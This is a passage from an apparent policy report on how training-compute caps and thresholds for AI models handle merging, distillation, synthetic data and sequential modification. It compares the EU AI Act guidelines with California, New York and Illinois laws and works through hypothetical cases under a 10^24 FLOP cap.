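Repeated merging can replace one larger run, with some loss of efficiency, up to the sizes that researchers have tried, but a single merge at the end of training has not been shown to do so. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a single run of 2.1×10^24 FLOP should have a loss about 12 percent lower than a run of 9×10^23 FLOP. None of the single-merge experiments compared the merged model with a single run that used the same total computation, but their gains were small or negative, so Case B is unlikely to close that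 gap. The merged model would also be too small, since a model meant for 2.1×10^24 FLOP should have about one and a half times as many parameters as one meant for 9×10^23 FLOP.

A merge can combine skills that the branches learned in parallel, especially with some distillation afterwards. This is useful enough that a cap that ignores merging leaves a real gap, but the gap is smaller than it looks from Case B's total.

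The two kinds of merging differ only in how often they happen, which makes it hard for a rule to distinguish them. The developer in Case B would use the same FLOP whether it merged the four copies once or ten thousand times. If eight sites each use 9×10^23 FLOP and merge every few minutes, they use 7.2×10^24 FLOP in total, equivalent to about 4.8×10^24 at one site on Epoch AI's figure. Each operator could claim to have run a lawful training run of its own. That claim is weak if the sites merge every 30 steps and stronger if they merge once a month. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* made a similar point about proposed identity checks on data-centre customers, which a developer could avoid by dividing a run into three or four pieces, each below the limit at its own facility.

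As written, Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit Case B if its 10^23 post-training cap covers newer models, because each branch adds four times that amount. But twenty branches of slightly under 10^23 each would add almost 2×10^24 to the base without breaking either limit, although the inspectors would have to approve every one.

### Adding up Case B

Even a regulator who knows about every run has to decide how to add them. The base took 5×10^23 FLOP and each of the four branches another 4×10^23, which gives three possible totals:

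| What the regulator counts | Calculation (×10^23) | Total FLOP | Over a 10^24 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longest path from the first run to the merged model | 5 + 4 | 9×10^23 | No |
| Every run once | 5 + 4 × 4 | 2.1×10^24 | Yes |
| All four paths added together | 4 × (5 + 4) | 3.6×10^24 | Yes |

The first method can miss any amount of parallel training, since forty branches would give the same 9×10^23 FLOP as four. The last method counts the base model four times. It happens to give the right result in Case B, but it would also forbid harmless merges. Suppose four hospitals each use 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune the same open-weight model, which took 3×10^23 FLOP to train. If they merge the results, this method gives a total of 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap, although the actual total is barely more than 3×10^23.

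Adding up the compute behind each model in a merge counts any shared training more than once, and this error grows very quickly with repeated merging. Suppose two sites each use an amount of compute c per round and merge their models after every round. The first merged model has used 2c. Both sites start the second round from that model, so adding up their paths gives 2 × (2c + c), or 6c, when they have used only 4c. After ten rounds the sum is 2,046c and the actual total is 20c. A per-lineage count should include every run once, which gives 20c, but only if the regulator's records show that both sites started each round from the same model.

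## Distillation and training data written by models

Merging combines models' parameters, so the models need a matching architecture and normally a common base. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, so a developer can use it to pass ability from a large model to a small one with a different design and no shared parameters. In Case C, the student took 5×10^23 FLOP to train but benefits from the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train its teacher.

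### Three ways to learn from a teacher

A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pre-training, the target is the single token that came next in the document. In classical distillation, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe it, the teacher's probabilities replace that single token as the target. At one position in a text, the loss is:

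loss = −Σ q(a) × log p(a)

Here q(a) is the probability the teacher gives to token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the". The teacher gives "stove" 0.6, "hob" 0.3 and "fire" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the loss is 1.20. A student that matched the teacher exactly would get the minimum, 0.90, which is above zero because the teacher spreads its probability over three words.

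If the document says "hob", ordinary training lowers the probability of "stove", even though "stove" is the likelier word. The teacher's probabilities contain more information about each position, so the student needs less text. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that distilled students matched ordinary ones with about a third of the data. They also tested whether the teacher's probabilities help only by making the student less overconfident. On a tenth of CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images, distillation added 25 points of accuracy, while softening the labels without a teacher added less than half a point.

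This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which a developer can get from its own models and from open-weight ones. Someone who has only a model's answers can still train on them. The teacher answers many questions, and the student learns to predict the answers like any other text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that calling this distillation is inaccurate, but a rule has to cover the practice because it also passes on the teacher's abilities.

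Both methods can leave the student helpless after its own mistakes. If it learns only from good solutions, it never practises continuing from a bad first step. On-policy distillation deals with this in a loop:

1. The student writes its own answer to a question.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
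4. The student writes new answers, and the loop repeats.

Song and Zheng explain the benefit with a result from imitation learning. When a learner is trained only on an expert's path, its worst-case total error grows with the square of the task's length. Asking the expert about the learner's own path slows that growth, provided the expert knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes. But a teacher can give bad advice when the student's answer has already gone wrong.

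When Liang and colleagues combined the six Kuaishou specialists into one model, the result depended on the method. Training on the specialists' written answers, after a judge had removed the wrong ones, recovered 11 percent of their average gain. Matching probabilities on text the specialists wrote recovered 24 percent, and plain on-policy distillation recovered 30 percent. The final version recovered 97 percent by using on-policy distillation with several additions, such as starting from a merged model and choosing questions that only the specialist could answer. The whole procedure took 585 H100-hours, or about 2×10^21 FLOP at the speed that MIRI's figures imply, which is a fifth of the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require approval. Because the specialists were the same size as the student, the experiment shows how to transfer skills but doesn't measure how much compute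 a small student saves.

### What a student costs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the computation into three parts:

total FLOP ≈ 3 × F_S × D_S + F_T × D_S + 3 × F_T × D_T

F_S and F_T are the FLOP that the student and the teacher need to process one token, roughly twice the number of parameters. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens in their training data. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher over the student's data, and the third is the teacher's training. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing it, so running a teacher three times the student's size over the student's data takes about as much compute as training the student. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) also found that the student's own training is the smaller part of the total compute.

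This limits what the developer in Case C can do. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a teacher trained with 4×10^25 FLOP has about 580 billion parameters. A student trained with 5×10^23 FLOP has about 65 billion parameters and learns from 1.3 trillion tokens. Running the teacher on all of those tokens to get its probabilities would take 1.5×10^24 FLOP, which is three times the student's training compute and over the cap by itself. The 10^22 FLOP in Case C is enough to run the teacher on only about 9 billion tokens. The student would therefore learn mostly from ordinary text, with a small amount of teacher-written text, probably at the end of training.

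A mixture-of-experts teacher takes much less compute to run because it uses only some of its parameters on each token. DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, could process the same 1.3 trillion tokens with about 10^23 FLOP. The applicable law determines whether the developer may leave that compute out of its total.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When a teacher already existed, distillation gave a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, until ordinary training caught up at an amount of compute that rose with the student's size. If the total included the teacher's training, distilling into one student never beat ordinary training. Past some point, a stronger teacher made a small student worse, because the teacher's predictions became too hard to copy.

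Distillation can fail to save compute even when the teacher's training isn't counted. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a small language model with three teachers of increasing size, and counted the compute used to train the student and run the teacher. In two of the three cases, distillation was less efficient than ordinary training, although it still needed less data.

These studies concern pre-training. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns against carrying such formulas over to on-policy distillation, where the student keeps producing new text to learn from. For the savings in post-training, the better evidence is what happened when DeepSeek used R1 to teach smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares their scores, in percent, on a competition mathematics exam (AIME), the MATH problems and the GPQA science questions:

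| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but it loses more than half on the other two tests. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training computation needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, so the saving depends on the test.

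Distilling R1 took little additional computation. Epoch AI estimates that it required about 4 billion tokens of data. Generating that much text with R1 takes about 3×10^20 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on it once takes about 8×10^20. The total is roughly 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of a 10^24 cap. The 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could do this in under a day. The total excludes the pre-training of the Qwen models, which a developer who starts from an open-weight model doesn't have to repeat.

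### Testing the tenfold estimate

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, let a developer match a model with as little as about a tenth of the computation. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate tasks to a new agent, which may go on to surpass them. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning.

The paper's own chart of distilled language models supports a smaller number. The best distilled models in it match the performance of undistilled ones while using 60 percent less computation, a factor of 2.5 (1 / (1 − 0.6)). The chart's data come from a 2023 paper on MiniLLM, one of the first on-policy distillation methods.

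Pistillo and Villalobos base the factor of ten on model size. They note that a student can be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher, citing TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than Google's BERT. They then assume that computation falls by the same factor as size. The two reductions were far from equal for DistilBERT, another student of BERT. It has 40 percent fewer parameters than BERT, a factor of about 1.7, but according to Epoch AI its training took 3 percent as much computation, a factor of 33.

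Both ratios compare the student with its teacher, but a regulator needs to know how much computation the student saves compared with a model trained from scratch to the same performance. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance, and a model trained from scratch to that slightly lower level would also have taken less computation than BERT did. The MiniLLM chart measures the saving against such a model.

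The evidence on the related methods comes from reinforcement-learning agents. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation saved a factor of 10 to 15 in matching the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 in surpassing it. It isn't clear that these figures apply to large language models.

Epoch AI's 2026 review reaches a similar middle position, guessing with low confidence that distillation reduces the computation needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth of the tokens. Its training involved more than distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to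 GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual recall.

I think "up to about 10x" is a reasonable ceiling for a broadly capable student model but a poor central estimate. For a single skill such as competition mathematics, that ceiling may be too low.

### Two remedies and an unreleased teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to cover distilled models. The first, a teacher test, would apply the rules to any student whose teacher was above the compute threshold, regardless of how much compute the student used. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for any model made by distillation, kickstarting or reincarnation. For these models, the American threshold, since revoked, would have fallen from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the European one would fall from 10^25 to 10^24.

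The teacher test also covers what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher. A developer trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that it sells. A regulator that looks only at products would see only a model below the threshold. Using large models to teach smaller commercial ones is ordinary practice, as Meta's Llama 4 family shows. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the small and mid-sized versions by distillation from a larger model, Behemoth, and later reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth's open release. Nothing suggests that Meta was trying to avoid a rule, but a developer who wanted to avoid one could do the same thing. Pistillo and Villalobos say that whether this works would depend on how thoroughly regulators verify reported computation and whether they check for models that a company uses only internally.

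Applied to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the two remedies give different answers:

| Training | Teacher test | Cap lowered to 10^23 for distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Case C: student of 5×10^23, teacher of 4×10^25 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An existing 32-billion-parameter model taught by R1, about 10^21 of new computation | Forbidden | Allowed, if only new computation counts |
| Case D: ten models of 3×10^23, each taught by the one before | Allowed | Forbidden from the second model on |
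| A hospital's small model taught by the open-weight model in Case G, with 10^20 of new computation | Forbidden | Allowed |

The right level for the lowered cap depends on how much compute distillation saves. If it saves a factor of 2.5, a student trained with 2×10^23 FLOP is equivalent to a model trained without distillation on 5×10^23, which is half the normal cap, yet the rule would forbid it. Setting the lowered cap at 4×10^23 would match that saving but would allow a student that had gained the full factor of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden would be small, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. But they also count hundreds of models above 10^23, the level of the lowered cap, and note that a team of six made Orca, a student of OpenAI's models.

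The teacher test doesn't depend on the saving, but it also has no lower limit. Any model trained on a thousand customer-service replies written by a large model would count as a student. An exemption for small amounts would help the hospital, which uses 10^20 FLOP, but teaching a 32-billion-parameter model with R1 takes only about ten times as much. A compute limit would have to fall between those two, and a large hospital project could easily exceed it.

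A breach is easier to find when a model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities than when it is trained on the teacher's written answers. Matching probabilities requires loading the teacher or a large file of its probabilities, which an inspector can see in the training code. Training on written answers leaves only text files, so the inspector would have to rely on records of where the text came from. Even an honest developer may not know how much of its web data came from a model.

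### Why a cap changes the problem

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about compute thresholds, not caps. Under a cap, training a teacher model above the limit is itself a violation, even if the developer never releases it or distills it into a student. The regulator therefore has to find the prohibited training run, which needs many chips and a good deal of power, rather than infer the teacher's existence from the student.

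A teacher above the cap can still be lawful, or beyond the regulator's reach, in three situations:

- It predates the cap, and nobody can recall an older model whose weights are open.
- It has an exemption, as a medical model might under MIRI's draft. A medical model with good general language skills could write training data on other subjects, so an exemption would need conditions on what the holder does with the outputs.
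- It comes from a country outside the agreement, or from another company's service, which raises its own question of whether the developer had permission to use the answers.

Case C belongs to the first situation, where the result of Busbridge and colleagues matters most. If a developer has to train the teacher within the same compute budget, distilling it into one student has no advantage over ordinary training. Case C has an advantage only because someone else used 4×10^25 FLOP on the teacher before the cap began.

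A cap on each run weakens that conclusion, because the developer could use just under 10^24 FLOP to train a teacher and just under 10^24 again to train the student. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that, for students above about 10 billion parameters and budgets above about 10^25 FLOP, the best plan divides the computation about equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. They extrapolated this from much smaller experiments. If it holds, counting only the student's run would cover about a third of the total.

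How much Case C matters depends on the cap's purpose. Epoch AI argues that distillation mainly helps a developer catch up with the teacher model, although Busbridge and colleagues found that some students outperformed their teachers. Distilling an old model into a smaller one therefore does limited damage if the aim is to stop anyone from building something more capable than what existed when the cap began, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to keep existing abilities from spreading or to let them become obsolete. A strong student also takes little compute to produce and is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI expects developers will still need if they want a model that reasons well in many settings.

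### Synthetic data and reward models

Developers also use models to write training data without trying to copy any particular teacher. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, to write training data for its small model phi-4. According to Epoch AI, producing this data took about 25 percent as much computation as phi-4's pre-training, which it calls a relatively extreme case.

Writing a token takes one pass through the model, and training on it takes about as much computation as three. If the model writing the data and the model being trained are the same size and the developer keeps everything, writing adds about a third to the computation used for training. If the developer keeps one answer in five, writing takes about five thirds as much computation as training. A cap that leaves out the writing gives developers a reason to use more computation on writing and selecting data and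 less on the training run that counts toward the cap.

The line between writing data and preparing it is also unclear. Developers use models to judge the quality of documents, discard bad ones and add worked steps to mathematics problems. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models invent practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A marking scheme may take few FLOP to write and still determine what the model learns, so counting that computation would barely raise the total.

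Reward models are another use of computation outside the main run. A reward model scores another model's answers for reinforcement learning, and training one can mean generating millions of answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Reward models are an awkward case for a rule about teachers. In on-policy distillation the teacher scores every token, while a reward model typically gives one score for a whole answer. Both pass on what an earlier training run learned, though a single score conveys much less. A developer could spend 9×10^23 FLOP on a reward model and another 9×10^23 on the model it trains, without any parameters or text passing between them. The teacher test would need to mention scores as well as outputs to cover this.

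### Models that write for their successors

In Case D, ten models are trained in sequence with 3×10^23 FLOP each, and each after the first learns from data written by the one before it. If the models are all the same size and each writes all of its successor's data, each round of writing takes about 10^23 FLOP. Nine rounds bring the total from 3×10^24 to 3.9×10^24 FLOP. No single model takes more than 4×10^23 FLOP, even counting the compute used to write its data.

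It is doubtful that the chain would produce a better model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites several papers that found that training on a model's own output can be harmful. The most optimistic work it cites found benefits in limited situations, but did not compare models that had used the same computation or data. The tenth model in a plain chain could easily be worse than the first, because each model inherits the errors of the one before it.

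The developer can improve the odds by using a program to check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct. Keeping only the successes gives the next model better data than the model that wrote the data could reliably produce. Case D is therefore a more plausible way around a cap for mathematics and programming than for general knowledge, where checking millions of answers is expensive.

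The teacher test would miss the chain because every teacher is below the cap. A tenfold lower cap would stop the chain at the second model, but it would also stop a developer from training a single model of 3×10^23 FLOP on a modest amount of text from its predecessor. Adding each teacher's training compute to its student's total would catch the chain at the fourth model, or at the third if the compute used to generate the text also counts. This rule would not require an estimate of how much compute distillation saves.

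## Per-model counting in existing laws

The European and American laws that measure training compute total the compute used to train one model, with some additions in the European case. They do not add a teacher model's training compute to its student's. These laws set thresholds rather than caps, but anyone drafting a cap will probably start from their definitions because developers already have to apply them.

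### What the European Union adds up

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market, may argue that it is an exception. Because the threshold is cumulative, compute from a model's separate training runs is added together. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts toward the total when they are meant to improve the model before deployment.

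The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply the detail. They do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes:

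- all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, in pre-training or later
- generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer throws away, so a developer who writes 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the cost of writing all 100
- the training behind any parameters that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point

The Commission lets providers leave out:

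- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the teacher in distillation
- training reward models and other auxiliary models
- evaluations and safety testing
- exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, and failed data experiments (how to treat abandoned runs is disputed)
- repeating calculations to save memory

The rule on discarded data removes an incentive that counting only training runs would create. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^23 FLOP on text from a model of the same size and keeps one answer in five. Generating all the answers, including the discarded ones, takes about 5×10^23 FLOP, so the total under the European rules is about 8×10^23 FLOP.

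The exemption for public data weakens this. The Commission exempts such data because it may be impossible to tell it from other public text, but a developer always knows which data it wrote itself. The developer in this example could publish its dataset and argue that its total had fallen back to 3×10^23. The Commission could respond by citing its general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities, though the list of exemptions favours the developer.

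The distillation exemption covers the teacher's training but includes nothing about running the teacher to produce its probabilities. Under the general rule, that computation should count. In Case C, running a dense teacher over all the student's data would exceed the cap by itself, while a mixture-of-experts teacher would leave the total well under it. A developer can stay under a limit by choosing a teacher that takes little compute to run, however much compute went into training it.

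### When a model begins

A per-model count needs a rule for deciding when two files are the same model. The European Commission acknowledges that distillation, merging and similar techniques make this hard, and it defines a model broadly. Under its definition, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model, before or after release. The developer in Case A therefore cannot restart the count by renaming each stage.

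The guidelines go further here than Recital 111, which refers to improvements "prior to deployment". A developer could release a weak model early, continue training it, and argue in court that the later computation does not count toward the total. The Commission has the better policy argument, because the count is meant to identify capable models and a model's release date does not affect its capability. Drafters of a cap could avoid the dispute by not mentioning deployment.

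The rule on starting parameters also covers model expansion. If a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it, the computation used to train the small model counts toward the larger model's total. The total does not include the computation that expansion saves.

Providers must estimate total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Those who expect to stay below must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use. Advance estimates would matter more under a cap, because finding an excess afterwards would not prevent the training.

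The Act's duties fall on those who put models on the market, so it is unclear whether they cover an "incognito" teacher that a company trains and never sells. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. Training the company's commercial model may be such a process, but the guidelines don't mention teachers in this context.

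The Commission can change much of this without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets it adjust the 10^25 threshold, and it expects to revise the guidelines as technology changes. The draft guidelines proposed a compute criterion of about 10^22 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised this to 10^23 in the final version because it decided that some of its small examples were research models that the Act was not meant to cover.

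### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model.

The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission admits that few modifications would meet the criterion now and describes it as forward-looking.

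A modifier that can't estimate how much computation the original model took uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3×10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (3.3×10^22) otherwise. Because 10^25 and 10^23 are the smallest totals that normally put a model in each class, the fixed limits are usually stricter than a third of the actual figure. Suppose a firm adds 5×10^22 FLOP to a model without systemic risk that took 4×10^24. That is about 1 percent of the original, so the firm would not be a provider if it knew the original figure, but it would be under the fixed limit.

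The rule is weakest when several firms modify a model in turn. Suppose the original provider trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, safely under the European threshold. Three unconnected firms then modify it one after another, and each adds 30 percent of the computation behind the model it receives:

| Modifier | FLOP behind the model it receives | FLOP added | Total afterwards | Addition as a share of the first model |
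|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8×10^24 | 2.4×10^24 | 1.04×10^25 | 30% |
| Second | 1.04×10^25 | 3.1×10^24 | 1.35×10^25 | 39% |
| Third | 1.35×10^25 | 4.1×10^24 | 1.76×10^25 | 51% |

The total passes 10^25 after the first modification and ends at 2.2 times the original. Whether any firm becomes responsible as a provider depends on what "the original model" means. If it means the model each firm received, none does, because each adds only 30 percent. If it means the first model in the chain, the second and third firms do. The Commission's text doesn't address chains of modifications. Even under the stricter reading, three firms could each add 30 percent of the first model's computation, bringing the total to 1.52×10^25 while each stayed below the one-third threshold.

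On the looser reading, nine such firms in a row could produce a model with more than ten times the original computation (1.3^9 = 10.6). The 15 percent proposal has the same compounding problem if a regulator doesn't total the additions, but here the additions come from different companies and nobody is required to total them.

The ratio is only indicative, so the Commission could find that a smaller modification changed the model significantly. For example, reasoning training on the scale of R1-Zero's might qualify despite falling below a third. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk regardless of how much computation was used to train it, but both options depend on someone noticing the model first.

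The ratio is a reasonable way to decide who must write the documentation, but a poor exemption from a cap. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP exempted modifications that used up to a third of the original model's training compute, anyone could use 1.3×10^24 FLOP, more than the cap allows for a new model, to modify an open-weight model trained with 4×10^24.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have adopted nearly the same definition. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the law does not cover a weather model, however much computation its training uses. The total includes computation for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement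 learning, or other ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same counting rule. So does the engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law-firm summary, describes the enacted Illinois law as counting the original run and any material modifications toward the total. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to two other law-firm summaries, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

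Cooley points out that post-training can now take a model over the compute threshold when pre-training did not. If a company pre-trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and adds 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model is a frontier model. For one developer working on one model, the state laws therefore reach the same result as the European rule.

None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data or merging. A developer could therefore argue that generating synthetic data is not training. Combining four branches might be a "material modification", but the wording refers to changes that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", and a merged model has several predecessors. A court could count the compute used for all four branches, or only the compute used for one branch and the base model.

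California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the definition of a frontier model. Because intended computation counts, a company that plans to train a model in four stages is covered from the first stage. But one person must have used, or intend to use, the whole amount. If two companies each contribute 6×10^25 operations to one model, they have trained a frontier model together, but each can say that it is not a frontier developer.

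The New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts partly close this gap by defining "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. California's list of definitions has no such entry. The law defines affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but uses the term only in the revenue test that decides which developers have the heavier duties.

The same definition makes SB 53 better suited than the EU's rule to covering an unreleased teacher model. A company becomes a frontier developer by training the model, even if it never sells it. Large frontier developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months. The law still doesn't cover the student model if its own training stays below the threshold.

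### The distillation clause that New York dropped

An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill classed any model made by distilling a frontier model as a frontier model itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December 2025 that kept this clause but applied it only if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the clause and brought the Act close to California's law.

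The $5 million minimum would have left out most of the distillation described so far. At MIRI's price of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, $5 million buys about 5×10^24 FLOP. The student in Case C would cost around $500,000 to train. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model, at 10^21 FLOP, would cost about $1,000.

The wording had other gaps. The New York State Senate print defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This excludes a student the same size as its teacher, as in Case D's chain of equal models. A developer could also argue that its student's capabilities were not similar enough to the teacher's, as the smallest DeepSeek student's plainly weren't in competition mathematics. The teacher also had to be a frontier model because of its own computation, so a second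 student taught by the first would not have been covered.

These gaps come from trying to describe a technique. The teacher test that Pistillo and Villalobos propose avoids some of them because it doesn't depend on the student's size or on how similar its abilities are to the teacher's.

### Earlier American tests

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It had no express rule for adding later fine-tuning to the total. An export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May used the same 10^26 threshold to decide which closed models' parameters needed an export licence.

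California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning. Its main definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. This compute threshold was fixed at 30 percent of the smallest covered model's computation, so the bill treated a 3×10^25 modification the same whether the base model had taken 10^26 or 10^27 operations. According to a California Legislature digest, a late version of the bill required a state agency to issue updated rules for the definition every year.

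Scaled down to a 10^24 FLOP cap, SB 1047's test would let a firm add any amount of training below 3×10^23 FLOP to a model above the cap. For the older models that developers are most likely to build on, this limit is much tighter than a one-third exemption. But it is about three times the post-training cap in MIRI's draft.

| Rule | Threshold | Later training | Synthetic data | Merged models | Distillation |
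|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines | 10^25 | Counts; another firm normally becomes a provider only above one-third | Counts unless public | All the merged training counts | Teacher's training left out |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Counts | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Counts | Not named | Not named | Not named |
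| RAISE Act as first signed (replaced) | 10^26 and over $100 million | Not named | Not named | Not named | Student covered if distillation cost over $5 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and over $100 million | Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 or more made a new covered model | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

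### Checking the total

Developers report these totals themselves, and the European Commission accepts two methods of estimating them. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

A thousand H100 chips running at half their top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. Compute for ordinary language models can also be estimated from model size and training data, usually by counting six operations per parameter per training token.

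An inspector can use each method to check the other. The achieved share of top speed, U, is the easiest number to understate. If the chips ran at 50 percent and the developer reports 30, the calculated total falls by 40 percent. The second method would reveal this if the training logs are accurate, because it uses the parameter count from the model file and the token count from the logs.

The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent, so a provider could use 1.04×10^25 FLOP, report 8×10^24, and still be within the tolerance. This does little harm when the estimate determines whether a provider has a duty to notify, but a cap with the same tolerance would let a developer exceed it accidentally or deliberately. The drafters could require the estimate plus its margin to stay under the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with a 30 percent margin could then report at most about 7.7×10^23.

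Some of the compute in the total leaves little evidence. An inspector who finds a million synthetic answers in a training set cannot tell from the set whether the developer generated one million or ten million. The discarded answers may no longer exist, and generating them meant running a finished model, which looks much like serving customers. Only logs of the model's use would show the difference.

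The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and order a recall. Illinois requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028 under the engrossed text, but only for large developers that already have a frontier model. A company that undercounts its training compute at 9×10^25 operations would therefore not be audited. New York removed its audit requirement in the 2026 amendments. Enforcing a cap would require inspecting developers who claim to be below it.

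### Cases A to G under a 10^24 cap

A per-model cap can borrow the European list with one change: it should total the computation behind a model's parameters whoever supplied it, with no exemption for modifiers. The one-third rule decides who has duties, and the question here is whether the training may happen at all. The results are:

| Case | Total that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: four stages | 3.6×10^24 | Forbidden from the second stage |
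| B: four merged branches | 2.1×10^24 | Forbidden |
| C: student of an older teacher | 5.1×10^23 | Allowed |
| D: ten models in a chain | At most 4×10^23 each | Allowed |
| E: two affiliated firms | 1.2×10^24 | Forbidden |
| F: five unrelated models | 3×10^23 each | Allowed |
| G: hospital fine-tuning | 4.0001×10^24 | Forbidden |

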